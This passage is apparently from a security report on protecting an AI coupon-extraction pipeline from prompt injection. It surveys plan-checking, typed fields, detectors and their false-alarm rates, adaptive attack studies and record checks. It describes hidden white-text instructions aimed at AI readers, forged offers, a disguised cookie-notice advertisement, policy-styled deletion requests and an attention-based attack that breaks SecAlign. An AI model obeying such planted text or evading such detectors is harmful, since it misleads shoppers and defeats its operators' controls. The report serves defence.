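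Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, extend CaMeL by checking the whole plan before any tool runs. CaMeL's own rules look at one tool call at a time, so they can't easily require, for example, that the agent eventually close every support ticket it opens. CaMeLoT converts the plan into a map of all the states it could pass through. A program then searches every path for a broken rule, such as:

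AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "in every state on every path", and a tainted value is one that comes from an untrusted source, so the rule forbids any payment whose recipient or amount came from outside text. If the search finds a violation, the planner receives a description of it and tries to repair the plan. CaMeLoT checks some paths through loops that the program can never take, so it may reject some safe plans.

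Agents that operate a screen are harder to protect, because the same click can log in or delete data depending on what is under the pointer. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches in advance for everything the agent might encounter. The average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches for CaMeL's plans in AgentDojo. On a benchmark of computer tasks, the agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

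Page text couldn't add a step to these plans, but it could influence which branch the agent took. The researchers disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. Most plans include a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent could click the advertisement and land on the attacker's site while following its plan correctly. A company whose agent clicks to reveal codes on coupon sites would be vulnerable to the same attack.

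### What typed fields buy

Every design that separates reading from acting needs a safe way to pass facts between the two. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, allow only four types of data to pass: whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. One of their test agents shopped online and had to consider product reviews, which anyone can write. A quarantined model scored each review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supported the product and, separately, on how relevant it was. A program calculated the median of each score across the reviews, so a single review had little influence. The buying agent saw only the two medians and the number of reviews.

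The attack success rate fell from 31.7% to zero for the shopping agent and from 63.0% to zero for an agent that arranged meetings, and neither completed fewer tasks than before. For an agent that repaired software, attack success fell from 98.9% to zero, but the share of bugs it fixed dropped from 68.3% to 45.0%. Bug reports contain explanations that numbers and categories can't capture. Coupon details, like meeting times, are much easier to express that way.

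A typed record leaves little room for instructions because a field with *N* allowed values can hold at most log₂ *N* bits of information.

| Field | Allowed values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | One of 5,000 on a list | 12.3 |
| Discount | A whole number from 0 to 100 | 6.7 |
| Expiry | A date within a year | 8.5 |
| Category | One of 20 | 4.3 |
| Code | 12 characters, each a capital letter or digit | 62.0 |
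| All five typed fields | | About 94 |
| Description | 500 characters from the 95 on an English keyboard | About 3,285 |

The description can hold about 35 times as much information as the other fields together. Both totals are upper limits, since ordinary English uses only a small fraction of possible character combinations.

The code accounts for two-thirds of the typed total and is the weakest of the five fields. Its twelve characters can spell a short word or two, so it wouldn't qualify as a safe type under Jacob and colleagues' rule. Programs can copy the code, so no model with tools needs to read it.

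The pipeline should also cap how many records a single page can produce, because an attacker could spread a message over many small values. Thirty-five coupon records have about the same capacity as one description. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists for the same reason.

The limited capacity of a published record's fields also limits what the record can leak, but secrets in the prompt can still get out. For example, a confidential commission rate, given as a whole percentage, fits in the discount field.

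A false value can take up no more space than a true one. Changing a discount from 20 to 60 uses the same 6.7 bits, and both numbers are valid. Jacob and colleagues state that their method doesn't prevent misinformation, so a company needs separate checks on whether the values are true.

### Letting a model write the parser

A pipeline can further reduce a model's exposure to page text by having the model write a fixed parser for each site instead of reading every page. *Evaluation of LLM-Based Strategies for the Extraction of Food Product Information* (Brosch, Brumm and colleagues) compared the two methods for extracting ingredient lists and nutritional values from 3,000 product pages from three German online shops.

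The parser method started with ten sample pages from a shop, which a model used to write several small functions that vote on whether a page contains the wanted information. A second model then extracted the data directly from one suitable page and wrote a parser meant to produce the same result. If the results differed, the model revised the parser up to five times, and could start again up to three times. The finished parser processed the shop's remaining pages. The program called the model again only if the parser found nothing on a page where the vote had predicted the information would be present.

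Having the model read every page directly took 1,000 calls per shop. The parser method averaged about 44, plus five to write the voting functions. Its accuracy was 96.48%, reported as 2.27% below that of direct reading, and varied from run to run. With direct reading, when a page for fresh fruit had no ingredient list, the model sometimes made one up from the product's name.

Brosch and colleagues weren't testing security, and their method still lets an attacker reach the model. A parser can't obey hostile text, but a site owner can change the layout until the parser fails and the program calls the model again. The model then reads a hostile page and writes code, which can do far more damage than a record. The company should run such code without access to secrets or the network. It is safer to have the model specify only where each field is on the page, in a fixed notation, and have an ordinary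 program extract it.

A parser that takes 44 calls to build saves a lot of money on a shop with 1,000 pages, but on a coupon site with 30 offers it saves money only if it keeps working on later visits. Parsers also suit values that appear in a regular place on the page, such as a code or an expiry date. Brosch and colleagues expect direct reading to do better with details in running text, so a coupon pipeline would probably use both methods.

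### The coupon pipeline, rebuilt

The table applies these designs to each stage of the pipeline.

| Stage | Who or what does the work | What page text can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Discover | A person approves each new source | Whether the site looks worth adding |
| Fetch | A program without logins opens approved addresses only | The content of its own page |
| Convert to text | An ordinary program; any model that reads images is quarantined | The text passed to the next stage |
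| Extract | A parser, or a quarantined model called once per page | The values in that page's records |
| Translate and categorise | The extraction model picks a category from the list; templates supply the wording in each language | The category |
| Store | A program adds the provenance label and saves the typed fields | Nothing beyond those values |
| Use | Programs filter and sort; the assistant sees safe typed fields and the names of variables | The ranking, through false values |

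The coupon site described earlier contains an instruction in white letters for any AI reader to praise an offer and include a certain web address. The instruction still reaches the extraction model, which may follow it. But the record has no field for praise, and a program fills in the link from the Harlow Boots entry in the company's merchant list rather than from the page. The site's owner could still change the white text to request a discount of 60, and the pipeline would accept that number.

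The sock shop's forged record can also still partly work. The shop's description imitates a second offer, from Harlow Boots at 70% off. The new assistant never receives the description, so the text can't mislead it later. But the extraction model may treat the text as two offers and return two records that both fit the schema. Shoppers who click on the false one will arrive at the real Harlow Boots, so the attacker gains no visitors, though a price-matching program could still act on the false 70% discount.

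The merchant list has a drawback too. A new shop isn't among the 5,000, so its offers have to wait until someone adds it. If hundreds of names arrive each week, the employee who approves them may stop looking closely, and an attacker needs to get only one lookalike name approved.

### What to do with the description

The sample record's description reads "20% off walking boots, online only, on orders over £50". Most of this can move into typed fields. A yes-or-no field can show that the offer is online only, and a whole number from 0 to 1,000 can give the minimum order in pounds. These two fields add about 11 bits, for a total of about 105. A template can then produce the sentence in any language, so no model has to translate text from a stranger. The company loses conditions that nobody anticipated, such as an offer only for students at one university, but a yes-or-no field for "other conditions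 apply" can at least send shoppers to the merchant's own page.

Companies that want to keep the original wording can store it apart from the typed fields, with its provenance label, and show it to people but not to any model with tools. If a newsletter needs the wording, the assistant can put a variable name in the draft, as in Willison's design, and the controller can insert the text after the assistant has finished. Shoppers would then read whatever the attacker wrote, so an employee should read the final text first, and software should remove any links.

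Asking a quarantined model to rewrite or summarise the description doesn't make it safe. Willison warned in 2023 that a model that has read hostile text may reproduce the attack in its output, verbatim or reworded. The rewrite or summary therefore needs the same untrusted label as the original.

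## How well do filters and record checks work?

The rebuilt pipeline still passes hostile text to its extraction model and accepts a discount of 60 when Harlow Boots offers 20. A company can add filters before the model reads a page, checks on the record the model returns, and database labels that let staff withdraw bad records later. Filters stop most crude attacks but few attackers who can keep trying. Record checks usually help more with coupons, because they can compare an offer with something the page's author doesn't control.

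### Keeping only what a visitor would see

A cleaning program can load a page in a browser, check the size, colour and position of every piece of text, and discard whatever a visitor couldn't read. It also removes HTML comments, metadata and headers. Most injections on the web are hidden in one of these ways, so cleaning would remove most of those a pipeline collects by chance. It doesn't remove false offers or hostile comments that visitors can see.

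Cleaning can also remove text the company wants. Many shops put an offer's conditions behind a "see details" button, so the conditions look like hidden text until someone clicks it. A program that removes all hidden text would drop Harlow Boots' £50 minimum order, but one that keeps any text a click can reveal could also keep an attacker's. Reading a screenshot with OCR avoids this choice, but OCR can mistake the zero in WALK20 for the letter O, and then the code fails.

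### Detectors and their scores

An injection detector is usually a small model that gives a piece of text a score from 0 to 1. The software blocks any text that scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared 15 detectors on three sets of attacks. BIPIA hides attacks in emails, tables and programming answers, and a second set comes from AgentDojo. For the third, Liu put attacks in the product names of a simulated online shop, because marketplace sellers write those names. For each set, Liu adjusted the detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. The table shows four of the detectors, and its last column gives false alarms on ordinary emails, web pages and software descriptions at the default threshold.

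| Detector | BIPIA attacks caught | AgentDojo attacks caught | Shop attacks caught | False alarms on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 9.4% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 57.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.1% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 1.1% |

PIGuard's developers trained it on 1,116 texts from BIPIA, which explains its best result. Training on an attack's wording didn't help when the surrounding text was new. In the shop, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks whose wording was in its training data and 55.8% of the others. A coupon company can therefore learn little from a published score about how a detector will handle coupon pages. The company can easily measure false alarms on its own pages, since nearly all of those pages are harmless.

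Some false alarms are predictable. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested 872 difficult harmless texts from outside sources and describes texts that received near-certain injection scores even though they contained security vocabulary and no hostile instruction. A detector with this fault could remove offers for antivirus software from the database. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) traces most of its false alarms to legitimate text that resembles instructions, and coupon pages are full of such text.

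A detector can help even when the extraction model is good at recognising attacks. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on classifying web pages and, separately, on carrying out tasks on them. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model flagged that page when asked only to look for attacks. A separate detection call before extraction could have stopped those attacks.

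It isn't clear whether the detector should run before or after cleaning. Chen and colleagues' own detector did best on the original page code. But Liu found that removing markup from software descriptions cut PIGuard's false alarms from 24.6% to 5.6%. A company can compare both orders on a sample of its pages.

### Ten hostile pages in a million

Suppose a pipeline reads a million pages a day and ten of them are hostile. Its detector catches 99% of hostile pages and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. On an average day it raises

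10 × 0.99 = 9.9 true alarms

999,990 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000 false alarms

Write *π* for the share of pages that are hostile, *s* for the share of hostile pages the detector catches, and *f* for the share of harmless pages it flags. The chance that a flagged page is hostile is

P(hostile | flagged) = *sπ* / (*sπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

which comes to about 0.2%, or one alarm in 506. If an employee needs two minutes per alarm, a day's alarms take 167 hours, or the full working day of 21 people. For half the alarms to be genuine, the detector could flag only about one harmless page in 100,000.

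Current detectors are far from that. The next table shows how many of a million harmless pages would be flagged at the false-alarm rates Chen and colleagues reported for page code. The share of attacks caught is calculated from their published accuracy.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless pages flagged | False alarms per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard, a small trained detector | 98% | 1.35% | 13,500 |
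| Claude Opus 5.5 with a detection prompt | About 80% | 4.03% | 40,300 |
| GPT-6 Astra with a detection prompt | 97% | 14.32% | 143,200 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with a detection prompt | 98% | 66.92% | 669,200 |

Ordinary coupon pages may cause fewer false alarms, because the harmless pages in this test were attacked pages with the injection removed. BrowseSafe-Guard also had an advantage because it was trained on pages from the same collection, the weakness Liu found in PIGuard's best score. But it costs only about $180 per million pages, compared with roughly $19,000 to $181,000 for the leading models.

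The same problem appears in real traffic. Chen and colleagues started with about 1.09 million pages that a classifier or a list of suspicious phrases had flagged while a browsing agent was in use. They had three models judge each page twice and kept only the 5.3% that received at least four of the six votes. Google met "an overwhelming number of false positive detections" in its web scan, so it filtered the matches in steps.

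A coupon pipeline can do the same. Suppose a second check keeps 95% of the true alarms and removes 98% of the false ones. That leaves about nine true alarms and 100 false ones, which one person can review in under four hours. The second check will do worse if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

Software can skip flagged pages without anyone investigating the alarms. The company then loses 0.5% of its pages, which is a small loss when at least a quarter of public coupon codes fail anyway. The losses will be uneven, however, because a shop whose template triggers the detector will be skipped every day, so staff should review alarms grouped by site. Software can also remove only the suspicious passage and keep the rest of the page, as *MINE* (2026) does. In its developers' test against an attacker who knew the method, two rival defences kept attack success low by discarding text the model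 needed, and correct answers fell below 10% with both on one set of questions.

### Attackers who try again

Most published tests of defences use a fixed list of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead let the attacker adapt to each of 12 published defences, ten designed to stop prompt injection and two designed to stop users from misusing a model themselves. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

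One of their methods was an automated search. A model writes several wordings, software tries them on the defended agent, and a second model scores how close each came to working. The first model then revises the most promising, for up to 800 attempts. The table gives results on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, as the agent. The attempts column shows the median number for attacks that worked.

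| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Attempts needed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting: special markers and a prompt tell the model which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Sandwiching: the software repeats the user's request after the outside text | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Protect AI detector | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
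| PIGuard detector | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| PromptGuard detector | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor, Google's commercial filter | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON: a second run with a different request exposes injected actions | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. Many successful attacks contained nothing that looked hostile. One presented deleting a file as a routine step required by company policy. A detector strict enough to block such text would also block many genuine business messages.

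People did even better than the search. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the search also attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The researchers still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

In the tests on detectors, the search received the detector's score after every attempt. The owner of a coupon site gets less feedback, seeing at most the published record the next day. But an owner with 46 offer pages can try 46 wordings overnight, and anyone can download PIGuard and test wordings against it on their own computer.

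Chen and colleagues' adaptive test is closer to coupon extraction because some of its attacks only had to change the agent's answer, which is all a false coupon description has to do. Injections copied unchanged from real websites succeeded on 0.5–4.0% of tasks. After up to 64 attempts with revisions, the success rates were 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and 79–95% for five other models. Attacks that only had to change the answer succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 41% of cases, compared with 8% for those that had to change a file, message or setting. No detector screened the agents' input in this test.

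### Defences built by fine-tuning

Developers can also fine-tune a model, or train it further on examples, to ignore instructions in outside text. Two such defences, StruQ and SecAlign, mark the outside text with reserved tokens. Software deletes any copies of those tokens from that text, so an attacker can't forge the boundary. SecAlign's developers reported almost no successful attacks, even from GCG, a standard program that searches for harmful strings of tokens.

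Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, broke both defences by using information from inside the model. When a language model chooses its next token, internal components called attention heads give each earlier token a weight, and each head's weights add up to 1. For head *h*, let *a*ₕ(*j*) be the weight on token *j*, and let *J* be the tokens of the attacker's instruction. The attack looks for extra tokens that minimise

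Σₕ *w*ₕ (1 − Σ_{*j* ∈ *J*} *a*ₕ(*j*))

where *w*ₕ is larger for heads that strongly affect the output the attacker wants. The sum is zero when those heads give all their weight to the attacker's instruction. The program then uses the tokens it has found as the starting point for a GCG search.

With 25 extra tokens, the attack succeeded against SecAlign in 57.5% of 40 cases on a Llama 3 model and 77.5% on a Mistral model. With the same number of tokens, GCG alone succeeded in 32.5% and 57.5%. The attacker only had to make the model print one word, but needed the model's weights and the full prompt. That is a strong assumption if a company uses a closed model. If it runs an open-weight model, the attacker can download the weights and needs to obtain only the prompt.

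### Replies in 2026

*AttriGuard* (2026) replies most directly to Nasr and colleagues. It presents a defence that examines what caused each of an agent's tool calls. Its developers attacked the defence with an adapted version of the same search, which succeeded 6.56% of the time with a Gemini model and 9.84% with a Llama model. Raising the limit from 200 to 500 attempts didn't help the attacker. In the same tests, the attack success rate against PIGuard rose from 4.92% with fixed attacks to 52.46% with the adapted search. AttriGuard's developers ran these tests themselves, and the defence has nothing to examine in an extraction model, which makes no tool calls.

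A defence can also look strong because the attack program failed. *RAISED* (2026) ran an adaptive attack that made no progress against most of the systems it tested. The paper doesn't count this as evidence of robustness, because a search that never receives a useful signal can't improve.

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) that the newest models remain vulnerable to stronger attackers. Recent Gemini models had failed on less than 1% of the attacks collected in Gray Swan's competition, but teams of agents that shared notes and copied each other's best attempts still found attacks that worked. In each of the 100 scenarios, the attacker's goal was a harmless but irrelevant tool call, so a model couldn't pass just by refusing to do damage. Resistance fell as the attacking model became more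 capable. Google had switched off the protections it normally adds around Gemini, so the result applies only to the models themselves.

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google updates those outer protections. Staff can change fixed rules, such as which links to remove, faster than they can retrain a model. A coupon company can do the same when it finds a new attack on one of its sources.

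### Checks on the finished record

Ordinary code can check a model's output regardless of what the source page says. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks that tried to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Code that searched each answer before delivery let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. Code can detect a secret it has been given, but it can detect a false discount only if it has data to compare the discount with.

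The easiest check is to compare an offer with the shop's past discounts. If Harlow Boots has never offered more than 25% off, software can hold the 60% discount for review. This check will also delay genuine clearance sales, the offers shoppers would most like to see.

Software can look for the offer on the merchant's own site, using the address in the company's merchant list instead of the link on the coupon page. A match is good evidence that the offer exists. Not finding it is weaker evidence that the offer is fake, because merchants send some codes only to newsletter subscribers or a single affiliate. The merchant's own claim may also be misleading, as European inspectors found with Black Friday prices.

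Trying the code at checkout is the best test of whether it works. A program or a person puts £100 boots in a basket, enters WALK20, reads the new total and stops before paying. The test doesn't cover new-customer or single-use codes, and it doesn't show the expiry date. Some shops block or forbid automated baskets, so the company may need permission. The company can save this test for popular offers and for codes it is about to delete, since someone could easily get a competitor's coupon removed by giving a false expiry date.

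A daily limit on changes protects against a source that suddenly turns hostile. Suppose a site supplies 1,000 records and normally changes about ten a day. If the software accepts 20 changes a day and holds the rest, someone who buys the domain needs 50 days to replace them all. The limit won't stop an isolated false offer, and an attacker who knows about the limit can stay below it.

People should review the records that could cost the most. If a review costs *c*, a false record would cost *L*, and the chance that the record is false is *p*, a review pays for itself when

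*p* > *c* / *L*

The false Harlow Boots discount could cost ACME £20,000 through price matching. A review costs £2, so checking such a record is worthwhile even if only one in 10,000 is false. For a record that appears on a web page and could cost at most £5, checking is worthwhile only if the chance that it is false exceeds 40%.

### When sources copy one another

Agreement between sites is convincing only if they got their information separately. Suppose each of five coupon sites gives a wrong discount for 30% of offers. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong about an offer is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, and the chance that they all give the same wrong discount is even lower. If four of the sites copy the fifth, all five will give the same wrong discount for 30% of offers.

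Coupon sites have an incentive to copy each other's offers because a longer list attracts more visitors. An attacker can get an offer onto several sites by planting it on one that others copy, or by registering five sites. The false phone numbers in Google's AI Overviews spread across many websites in a similar way.

Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared facts. Two sites may both list WALK20 because the shop announced it, but if both misspell the shop's name in the same way, one probably copied the other. Software can also record which site usually publishes first and whether several sites have the same owner or affiliate account. It should then count the linked sites as one source.

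A majority of sites can be wrong even when all of them are honest and independent. When a shop ends an offer early, most sites will still list the old date, and the one that has updated its page will look like the outlier. A direct feed from the merchant or a checkout test should therefore outweigh any number of coupon sites.

### Provenance labels and a holding area

Each field needs its own provenance label, because a record may take its code from one site and its expiry date from another. A useful label includes the page address, the fetch time, a link to the saved server response, and the versions of the converter, prompt and model. Anything the company derives from the record, such as a translation or a ranking, needs a link back to that record.

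These labels are good for tracing damage, but detectors that rely on them can raise false alarms. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a detector that used provenance to find poisoned entries in an agent's memory. On harmless tasks, it flagged every session in which the agent looked something up in memory before sending an email, which several leading models did routinely.

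A holding area keeps new records away from shoppers and other programs until they pass the checks. The delay doesn't detect bad records by itself, so it must last long enough for the merchant comparison or checkout test to run. Holding every record for a day would make the company miss one-day sales. To avoid this, the company can release routine updates from established sources immediately and hold records from new sources or from sources that have exceeded their daily limit.

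### Recovering from a bad source

In this invented example, a coupon site's domain lapses and a stranger buys it on 3 March. On 10 March, a shopper complains about a false offer.

1. Staff block the site and pause the newsletter and price matching.
2. They compare saved copies of its pages. The first suspicious change is on 3 March, but the last confirmed check of the site's ownership was on 1 March, so they distrust everything from 1 March onwards.
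3. A search of the labels finds 412 records with at least one field from the site since that date. For 260 of them it is the only source, and staff withdraw these. The other 152 have a second source, so software recalculates them without the bad site.
4. The links lead to ten daily rankings, some translations, entries in the search index and one lowered boot price. Staff delete or recalculate these and restore the price.
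5. Earlier versions exist for 190 of the withdrawn records. These go through the normal checks again, because some of the offers have expired since.
6. Staff add the deleted records to a list that the software applies whenever it restores a backup. Otherwise an old copy could bring the false offers back.

The company can't recall a newsletter it has already sent or recover the money it lost on boots. But because each field was labeled, it didn't have to recheck every record that had changed since 1 March.

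### Source registers and the AI bill of materials

Step 2 depended on knowing when somebody had last checked who owned the site. A source register records this date in its entry for each source. The entry also lists who approved the source and why, who owns the domain and when its registration expires, which fields the company takes from the source, and how many changes a day are normal. Software can fill in some of this and warn staff before a registration lapses.

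In May 2026, the G7 (2026) published voluntary guidance on a related list, the AI bill of materials that Blueinfy recommends. The guidance sets out the list's minimum contents, which add to those of an ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM). SecurityWeek gives the seven groups of entries: metadata about the list itself, models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures, performance indicators and properties of the whole system. Morgan Lewis suggests in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that the guidance could help companies meet some duties under the EU AI Act. The French cybersecurity agency, in ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), expects the guidance to change as the technology does.

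None of the seven groups is specifically for live web sources. The closest is the datasets group, which covers the identity and provenance of data used during a model's life cycle, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. This group suits a fixed collection of training images better than a coupon page that changes every few hours. A company can still attach its source register to the inventory to list the model, the converter and the coupon sites together.

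The OWASP list for agents has a similar gap. OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, published ten risks for agentic applications in December 2025, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises. "Agent goal hijack" covers the white-text instruction on the coupon page, and "memory and context poisoning" covers the stored injection that a later assistant reads. The supply-chain entry covers compromised tools, prompts, plugins and other agents. A false discount that contains no instruction doesn't clearly fit any of these entries, so a team that worked only from the list could overlook the easiest attack on its database.

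An inventory also can't show that a source has turned hostile. When the stranger bought the coupon site on 3 March, its address and its entry in any bill of materials stayed the same. The inventory would have helped only if someone had compared it with the domain's registration record that week.
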